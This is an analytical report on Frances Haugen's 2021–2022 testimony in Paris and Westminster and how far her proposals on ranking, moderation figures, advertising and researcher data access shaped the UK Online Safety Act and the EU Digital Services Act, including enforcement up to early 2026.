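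EDRi also wanted large platforms to allow third-party recommender systems, so that users could have another organisation rank their feeds for something other than engagement. EDRi says Haugen dismissed this idea too, but does not report her reasons. Piccardi and colleagues later showed that it is technically feasible by reordering X users' feeds with a browser extension. However, it helps only people who choose to switch, and the small minority who see the most harmful content may be the least likely to switch.

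Haugen and EDRi also disagreed about advertising. EDRi wanted to phase out advertising based on personal data. It argued that few people would read reports on how advertisers had targeted them, and that those who did could do little about it. According to The Next Web's *The Facebook whistleblower’s must-have rules to rein in social media* (2021), Haugen advised against an outright ban and preferred to let users choose, but she would prohibit targeting with data from outside companies such as credit card firms. She told the French Senate that Facebook could probably make a profit without targeted advertising, though a smaller one. In May 2022 she welcomed the EU's decision to ban targeted advertising to minors.

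EDRi is right that disclosure achieves little if nobody has to act on it, but Haugen had also asked for audited plans to reduce each harm. A ban on targeted advertising would leave engagement-based ranking in place, because platforms also earn more from untargeted advertisements when people stay longer. Schaldemose's proposal on profiling came closer to addressing the problem Haugen described, since it dealt with the use of personal data in the feed itself.

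### The two Paris hearings

Haugen appeared before both houses of the French parliament on 10 November. The National Assembly's economic affairs and law committees questioned her jointly at 9 am. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires économiques* (2021) lists the members of the economic affairs committee who attended, but states that the hearing has no written record and refers readers to a video. She may have discussed wifi data with the deputies. According to the Senate's record, Laurent Lafon, who chaired the Senate's culture committee, asked her that afternoon about a remark she had made "this morning" on what Facebook could do with such data, but he did not say where she had made it.

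The Senate kept a full record in French and later printed it with its minutes for the week of 29 November. Its culture and European affairs committees questioned her for 80 minutes. Two of the senators, Catherine Morin-Desailly and Florence Blatrix Contat, were preparing a report on the DSA. Haugen's opening statement repeated much of what she had said in Brussels, but the senators' questions drew more exact advice about data:

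- **Privacy:** Facebook was citing the EU's data protection law as a reason to withhold some data. Haugen wanted the DSA to define privacy so that the company could not use this excuse for aggregate figures, such as the number of users in a city who had seen ten self-harm posts.
- **Methods:** Facebook should publish how it produced each set of data. She recalled that academics had recently caught the company supplying figures that did not match earlier ones.
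- **Staffing:** the DSA should require the number of people working on each danger, such as terrorism or child exploitation, and the number of cases in each country. Google, she said, had once counted engineers' secretaries as technical staff to make it look as if more women held technical jobs.

Morin-Desailly asked whether companies might use trade secrecy to get around the DSA's rules on access for researchers. Haugen said independent access was vital, but did not return to the trade-secrets exemption she had criticised in Brussels.

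She also told the senators that Facebook could have 90% less misinformation the next day by giving up a few points of profit, a bolder claim about misinformation than any she had made in London. She gave no source, and the figure is far above the minimum of 24% that Bagchi and colleagues later estimated for Facebook's emergency changes of November 2020.

### Moderation in French

Lafon said that Facebook's representatives had never given the Senate a precise account of their moderation, and asked how many moderators worked in French. Haugen did not know. She said that 87% of the operational budget had gone to English in September 2020, and she thought that about three quarters of Facebook's 30,000 moderators worked in English, which would leave about 7,500 for all other languages. She added that the company did not adapt its systems to the different kinds of French spoken in France and Algeria.

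Her most specific evidence was an internal audit from April 2020 of how well Facebook's systems classified covid-19 content in 15 languages. French had some of the worst results, along with Arabic and Hindi, though she thought they might have improved slightly two months later. She told the senators that people in France undoubtedly saw more toxic content than she did in the United States. The audit makes this plausible but doesn't establish it, because it covered one subject and measured the software's accuracy, not what users saw.

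Facebook said it kept such information private because publishing it would help people who wanted to evade its systems. Haugen answered that those people already knew where the gaps were, and only the public did not. Her answer is persuasive for a list of languages, which anyone can test by posting in them, but less so for the detailed workings of a detection system.

### The Bronner commission

Haugen also gave an interview to the Bronner commission, an advisory group of experts on disinformation that President Emmanuel Macron had set up. Vie publique's *Sommaire des PV d'auditions* contains an undated summary of the interview. The summary paraphrases her, so it is weaker evidence of her exact words than the Senate's record.

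Much of the summary is familiar, but it includes one practical suggestion that is not in the Senate's record. Haugen said researchers should combine their requests for data into a single list, because Facebook would find a specific, collective demand harder to refuse. She also said that groups with more than 1,000 members should have to recruit their own moderators. In London she had suggested 10,000, so she does not seem to have settled on a threshold.

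According to the summary, she also doubted that auditors under the DSA would notice harms that Facebook had missed, because the auditors would probably come from the technology industry. The same objection applies to her advice in Brussels that MEPs consult former Facebook and Google employees. She wanted a regulator to consult outsiders as well, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

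The commission interviewed Anton Maria Battesti, Facebook's public affairs manager in France, on 15 November. He said that Facebook supported the DSA because national laws differed too much, and he listed four programmes that shared data with outsiders. One was CrowdTangle, a tool for searching public posts, which he said 74 researchers used. The summary doesn't make clear whether he meant only researchers in France. Haugen had told the Senate that 10,000 independent researchers could study Twitter's public data. When the commission asked whether Facebook told users about changes to its algorithms, Battesti said it did not.

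### The French whistleblower bill

At the start of the Senate hearing, Jean-François Rapin, who chaired the European affairs committee, mentioned that parliament was about to examine a bill to protect whistleblowers, which would put a 2019 EU directive into French law. Haugen did not comment on the bill. When Senator Annick Billon asked what would help people come forward, Haugen said that they needed coaching on how to do so safely, as well as legal protection. She had lived with her mother, a pastor, for six months while she struggled with her own decision. She said that an American bus driver would have found an emergency number in the break room, but she had worked on matters of national security without one.

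The National Assembly debated the bill a week later, on 17 November. The text in the Assemblée nationale's *Articles, amendements et annexes* (2021) covers people who report a threat or harm to the public interest, as well as those who report crimes. This matters for disclosures like Haugen's because ranking posts by engagement was legal. The bill also protected people and non-profit organisations that help whistleblowers. She had asked for similar support, but the EU directive had already protected individual helpers. The articles on who counts as a whistleblower and how to report do not mention her, and the bill was already before parliament when she arrived in Paris. Her visit may have helped its supporters make their case, but there is no evidence that she influenced its wording.

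## Which of her proposals reached the Online Safety Act and the Digital Services Act

Most of Haugen's proposals that became law were already in the two drafts, or had so many other supporters that lawmakers would probably have adopted them without her. The influence of her evidence is clearest in a list of design changes that the UK's joint committee recommended in December 2021, which the government refused to make binding. The table compares the final laws with the drafts she was discussing.

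| What Haugen wanted | Online Safety Act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments that cover ranking | In the draft; sections 9 and 11 | In the draft; Article 34 |
| Coverage of harm to elections and public debate | Refused as a general duty | Partly in the draft; widened in Article 34 |
| Design changes such as slower sharing | General design duty in section 10; no limit on sharing | In the draft; Article 35; no limit on sharing |
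| Exposure figures for separate groups of users | Children's age groups only; section 11 | No duty to publish; researchers can request data under Article 40 |
| Data for outside researchers | Refused in 2023; ministers gained a power in 2025, section 154A | In the draft; widened in Article 40 |
| Rules for paid advertisements | Added for fraud only; sections 38 and 39 | In the draft; widened in Articles 26, 28 and 39 |
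| Duties on content that is legal but harmful to adults | Dropped; optional filters in section 15 | Only as part of systemic risk; Article 34 |
| No broad media exemption | Refused; section 18 protects publishers | Exemption rejected; partial return in a separate law |
| Moderation figures for each language | No fixed duty; Ofcom can ask under section 77 | Added; Article 42 |

### Already in the drafts

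The duty to assess risks from algorithms is the most important provision that predates her testimony. Ofcom's power to demand information, the DSA's yearly audits and its option of a feed without profiling (now in Article 38) also predate it.

Her testimony may still have helped these provisions survive lobbying. Carnegie UK, a foundation that shared her view that the law should regulate platforms' systems, wrote after the committee reported that her revelations had "raised the profile of this topic still further". It also said the committee had taken up recommendations from Carnegie UK and others and turned the focus back to companies' systems. The foundation described her mainly as drawing attention to an argument that others were already making.

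### Changes that followed her evidence

The joint committee published its report on 14 December 2021. It wanted Ofcom to write a mandatory safety-by-design code, and it listed risks the code might cover, with possible remedies. The remedies for content that spread too easily included limits on one-click sharing, active moderation in groups above a certain size, and special arrangements at times such as elections. These correspond to Haugen's limit on resharing, her rule for large groups and Facebook's break-glass measures.

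Sanjay Bhandari, chair of the football anti-discrimination charity Kick It Out, also wanted to slow sharing down, as Haugen did. He recalled in the House of Commons' *Online Safety Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2022) that he had asked the committee for "greater friction in the system". The rule about group size is more distinctive and probably came from her.

The committee intended the code partly to address disinformation. Stephen Kinsella of the campaign group Clean Up the Internet pointed out that it could address at least some of the societal harms that the draft Bill didn't tackle directly.

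MPs debated the report on 13 January 2022. Damian Collins, who had chaired the committee, cited Haugen on how platforms' systems steer vulnerable people towards content that makes them more vulnerable (House of Commons, *Draft Online Safety Bill Report*, 2022). He said companies must be liable for the systems they had created.

The UK Government's *Government Response to the Report of the Joint Committee* (March 2022) says the revised Bill incorporated 66 of the committee's recommendations, but it rejects binding codes on the ground that the existing approach "drives innovation within safety technology". The Bill would instead name the kinds of measures companies should take. In the final Act, section 10 lists the design of algorithms and other features among these measures, and section 1 says services should be safe by design. Neither section mentions resharing or large groups. A company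 that follows Ofcom's code is treated as complying, but it may take other measures that meet the duty.

The government also accepted that Ofcom should be able to act at once on a poor risk assessment. While it redid the assessment, a company would have to reduce the risks it had missed. Haugen had warned the committee that Facebook would submit a poor assessment, and the committee had asked for minimum quality standards.

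In the EU, two changes fit her advice closely. One is in Article 34, which closes the gap left by the word "intentional" in the Commission's draft by covering any actual or foreseeable negative effect on civic discourse and elections from a platform's design, functioning or use. But MEPs had tabled more than 2,000 amendments before her hearing, so the timing alone doesn't show that Haugen caused this change.

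Article 42 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report how many moderators they have for each official EU language, those moderators' qualifications, and how accurate their automated systems are in each language. The Commission's draft did not require this breakdown by language, and Haugen had asked for very similar figures in London and Paris. In its first report, in November 2023, X listed 2,294 moderators working in English and 52 in French. The rule does not require figures for Ethiopian languages.

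### Changes that many people wanted

Haugen had asked the joint committee to bring paid advertisements into the Bill, but so had many others, and the pressure for the change didn't depend on her. Collins told MPs that two select committees had advised him to cover online fraud. The Labour MP Margaret Hodge said that everybody who gave evidence had "pleaded" for the inclusion of paid-for scams, though Facebook's Chris Yiu had argued against covering advertisements.

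The government conceded on fraud, adding a duty for Category 1 services and large search engines to prevent users from encountering fraudulent advertisements. It also made boosted posts, which users pay to promote, subject to the ordinary safety duties. It left other harmful advertising to a separate review, so the Act does not address Haugen's own complaint that angry campaigns cost less to run than calm ones.

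Ministers also brought forward criminal liability for managers who fail to comply with Ofcom's information requests. The draft had left this for a later decision, but the revised Bill would introduce it about two months after enactment. Hodge, not Haugen, had asked for faster action on directors' liability.

The DSA moved towards the kind of enforcement she favoured. She had doubted that 27 national regulators could each find enough experts, and the final law gives the Commission the main role in supervising the largest platforms. The member governments adopted that approach in the Council's position on 25 November 2021, two weeks after her Paris hearings. They had another reason to do so: many large technology companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so a purely national system would have left most of the work to that country. The Commission has since opened a European Centre for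 Algorithmic Transparency in Seville to help it examine ranking systems.

France held the Council presidency during the final negotiations on the Digital Services Act, which ended in agreement on 23 April 2022. French ministers were therefore well placed to press points that Haugen had raised in Paris. But a presidency has to represent all the member governments, and the Council had settled its position before France took over.

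The final text of the Digital Services Act also prohibits dark patterns on online platforms and advertising to minors based on profiling. Haugen supported both bans, and many MEPs already supported them before she testified.

### What the UK refused

The joint committee said in paragraph 111 of its report that the law must address disinformation intended to disrupt elections, in the Elections Bill if not in the Online Safety Bill. The government agreed that such disinformation was a danger but pointed to other work, including a unit that dealt with social media companies over disinformation, its Defending Democracy programme, and rules requiring online campaign material to show who was behind it.

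In paragraph 112, the committee wanted Ofcom and the Information Commissioner to decide how to investigate whether companies could legally profile users based on inferences about their politics, religion or sexuality. The government replied that data protection law already protected people and that the two regulators would work closely together. The reply included no duty for platforms to examine how their ranking affected public debate.

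Parliament later made foreign interference one of the offences that platforms must deal with under the Act. That offence can cover a covert campaign by the Russian state, but not a rumour that starts in Britain and spreads because people react to it. In July 2025 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded that the Act, even if fully in force, would have made little difference to the false claims that circulated before the riots of summer 2024.

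Haugen also failed to save the duties on content that is legal but harmful to adults. The joint committee wanted to replace the clause containing them with rules based on existing offences. The government first kept a narrower version, then dropped it in November 2022 after critics argued that companies would delete lawful speech to be safe. Section 15 instead requires the largest services to offer adults tools for seeing less of certain material, such as posts encouraging eating disorders. This respects adults' choices, but someone already absorbed in such posts may not use the tools.

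The Act also requires those services to apply their own terms consistently, much as Haugen had asked the EU to require. The duty extends only to what the terms prohibit, so Meta's decision to relax its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025 would leave a regulator with less to enforce.

### Her return to Westminster in May 2022

Haugen gave evidence again on 26 May 2022 to the Public Bill Committee, which could amend the Bill line by line. She asked the committee to write minimum standards for risk assessments into the law because she feared Facebook's lobbyists would otherwise weaken them.

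Haugen wanted Facebook to publish how many of the users it believed to be 14 had been on the platform since they were 10. The figure would show how well the company had kept young children out. It wouldn't rely on the birthdays children typed in, because Facebook estimates users' real ages for advertising. The Online Safety Act gives Ofcom wide powers to demand information but doesn't specifically require this statistic.

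Haugen wanted researchers to get access to platform data when the Bill passed, or within three months, instead of after a report by Ofcom that might recommend nothing. Chris Philp, the minister, asked her whether Meta had been truthful when it told the committee that it cooperated openly with researchers. She said the claim showed "a commendable level of chutzpah", since academics had begged in vain for data as basic as a weekly list of the 10,000 most widely distributed links.

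Parliament kept the requirement for Ofcom to produce a report but gave researchers no right of access to data. In June 2025, more than three years after Haugen's request, the Data (Use and Access) Act added section 154A to the Online Safety Act. This section allows ministers to make regulations requiring companies to supply data for online safety research. When Ofcom published its report the following month, researchers' access still depended on ministers making those regulations.

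She also criticised the Bill's protection for "content of democratic importance", saying that software had no chance of identifying it well in the next 30 years. That forecast now looks too pessimistic, since within about two years Piccardi and colleagues were using a language model to find posts hostile to democratic norms in people's feeds. She also objected that the category is ambiguous, which is harder to solve with better software. The Act kept the protection in section 17, but it only requires platforms to take the importance of free expression into account when they moderate such content.

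Her advice on news publishers fared worse. She repeated her warning about bloggers and asked MPs for a much tighter definition of a publication. The Act still sets conditions for publishers, but section 18 adds a protection that the 2021 draft lacked. Before a Category 1 service removes or restricts a recognised publisher's content, it must normally notify the publisher, give reasons and allow time to reply. There are exceptions, including for content that could expose the platform to legal liability, but the service would usually have to wait before acting against a false story that is legal.

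Haugen worried that Facebook might pay a fine and accept a profit margin of 25% instead of 35% rather than publish damaging assessments. She said penalties under laws like the DSA reached 10% of global profits, though the drop in margin she described matches a fine of 10% of revenue. The DSA's actual maximum is 6% of worldwide turnover. Philp told her that the UK limit was 10% of revenue and that named executives could face up to two years in prison for withholding information. Haugen, who had compared criminal sanctions to gasoline seven months earlier, replied, "Oh, good. That's wonderful."

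### Where the DSA stopped short

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers more access to data than the Commission had proposed. Non-profit research organisations, as well as universities, can qualify for internal data. Researchers who meet a shorter list of conditions can get data that is already public, in real time where technically possible. This access to public data is the closest either law comes to the firehose Haugen proposed, but it doesn't cover posts in private groups, even those seen by thousands of members.

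Under the Digital Services Act, platforms can still ask for changes to a request for internal data if the data would expose trade secrets. The preamble says commercial interests should not lead to a refusal of data that the research needs, which limits the excuse Haugen had warned about but doesn't remove it. Companies also still choose and pay their auditors. Article 37 bars an auditor from selling the same platform certain other services and from auditing it for more than ten years in a row, but that leaves a long period in which an auditor may want to be rehired.

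Haugen's request that companies name the person behind each product change reached the Digital Services Act in a more general form. Article 41 requires a compliance department that is independent of the people who run the product, with a head who reports directly to the company's management. Companies do not have to record who made a particular change, such as doubling the weight of comments.

Haugen was nonetheless pleased with the result. Five days after the negotiators reached agreement, the New York Times published an article by her under a headline saying Europe was making social media better without curtailing free speech.

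### The media exemption

The European Parliament's Internal Market committee adopted its text on 14 December 2021, the same day as the British report, and left out the media exemption that Haugen had opposed. Supporters tried again when the full Parliament voted on 20 January 2022, and the dispute centred on amendments 511 and 513. Parliament's position, adopted by 530 votes to 78, did not prohibit platforms from removing or demoting publishers' content, but it required their terms to respect media freedom and pluralism. Article 14 of the DSA keeps a similar principle.

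The strongest evidence of Haugen's influence in Brussels is that the committee rejected the proposed exemption five weeks after hearing her argue against it. But disinformation researchers and digital rights groups had also campaigned against the exemption, so she strengthened an existing coalition.

Part of the idea returned in Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied since August 2025. Its 24-hour notice period is much weaker than a ban on removal. The duty also doesn't apply when a platform acts against illegal content or to reduce a systemic risk under the DSA, so Facebook could still move quickly against a sham newspaper in an organised campaign if it first decided that the site presented such a risk.

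### Enforcement since the laws took effect

Under Ofcom's first code on illegal content, which took effect in March 2025, some services that test changes to their recommender systems are expected to measure whether those changes expose people to more illegal content. For example, a platform that gave comments more weight in the feeds of 1% of its users would have to compare how much illegal content those users and everyone else saw. This is close to what Haugen wanted from Facebook, though it covers only illegal material.

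The children's code followed in July 2025. Under it, risky services should keep the most harmful content, such as posts promoting self-harm, out of children's recommended feeds and show children less of other harmful material. Ofcom chose to regulate ranking according to the type of content, although Haugen had preferred content-neutral measures.

In June 2025 Ofcom proposed further measures, including plans for crises and a rule to keep possibly illegal posts out of recommendations until someone has checked them. Both resemble the emergency settings that Haugen said Facebook should use all the time. Ofcom's early fines concerned other matters. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering information requests, and that December it fined a pornography company £1 million over its age checks.

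The EU's detailed rules on access to internal data took effect on 29 October 2025. Platforms must publish an overview of the data they hold, and researchers apply for access through a national regulator, which for Meta is Ireland's. Researchers may request data such as the content that individual users saw and the results of tests on new features. An outside team could use the data on what users saw to do the segmented analysis that Haugen wanted Facebook to publish.

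The Commission opened two cases against Meta in 2024. The first concerned deceptive advertising, disinformation and Meta's decision to close CrowdTangle, which Battesti had cited in Paris as a way of sharing data. In the second, the Commission investigated whether Facebook and Instagram, including their algorithms, encouraged addictive behaviour in children. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta had made it too hard for researchers to obtain public data and for users to report illegal content. These findings did not cover ranking. The Commission fined X €120 million that December, partly over researchers' access to data.

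Regulators and courts have addressed feeds more directly in other cases. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram an easy way to choose a feed without profiling, and to stop switching them back to the ranked feed. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive, citing its personalised recommendations along with features such as infinite scroll.
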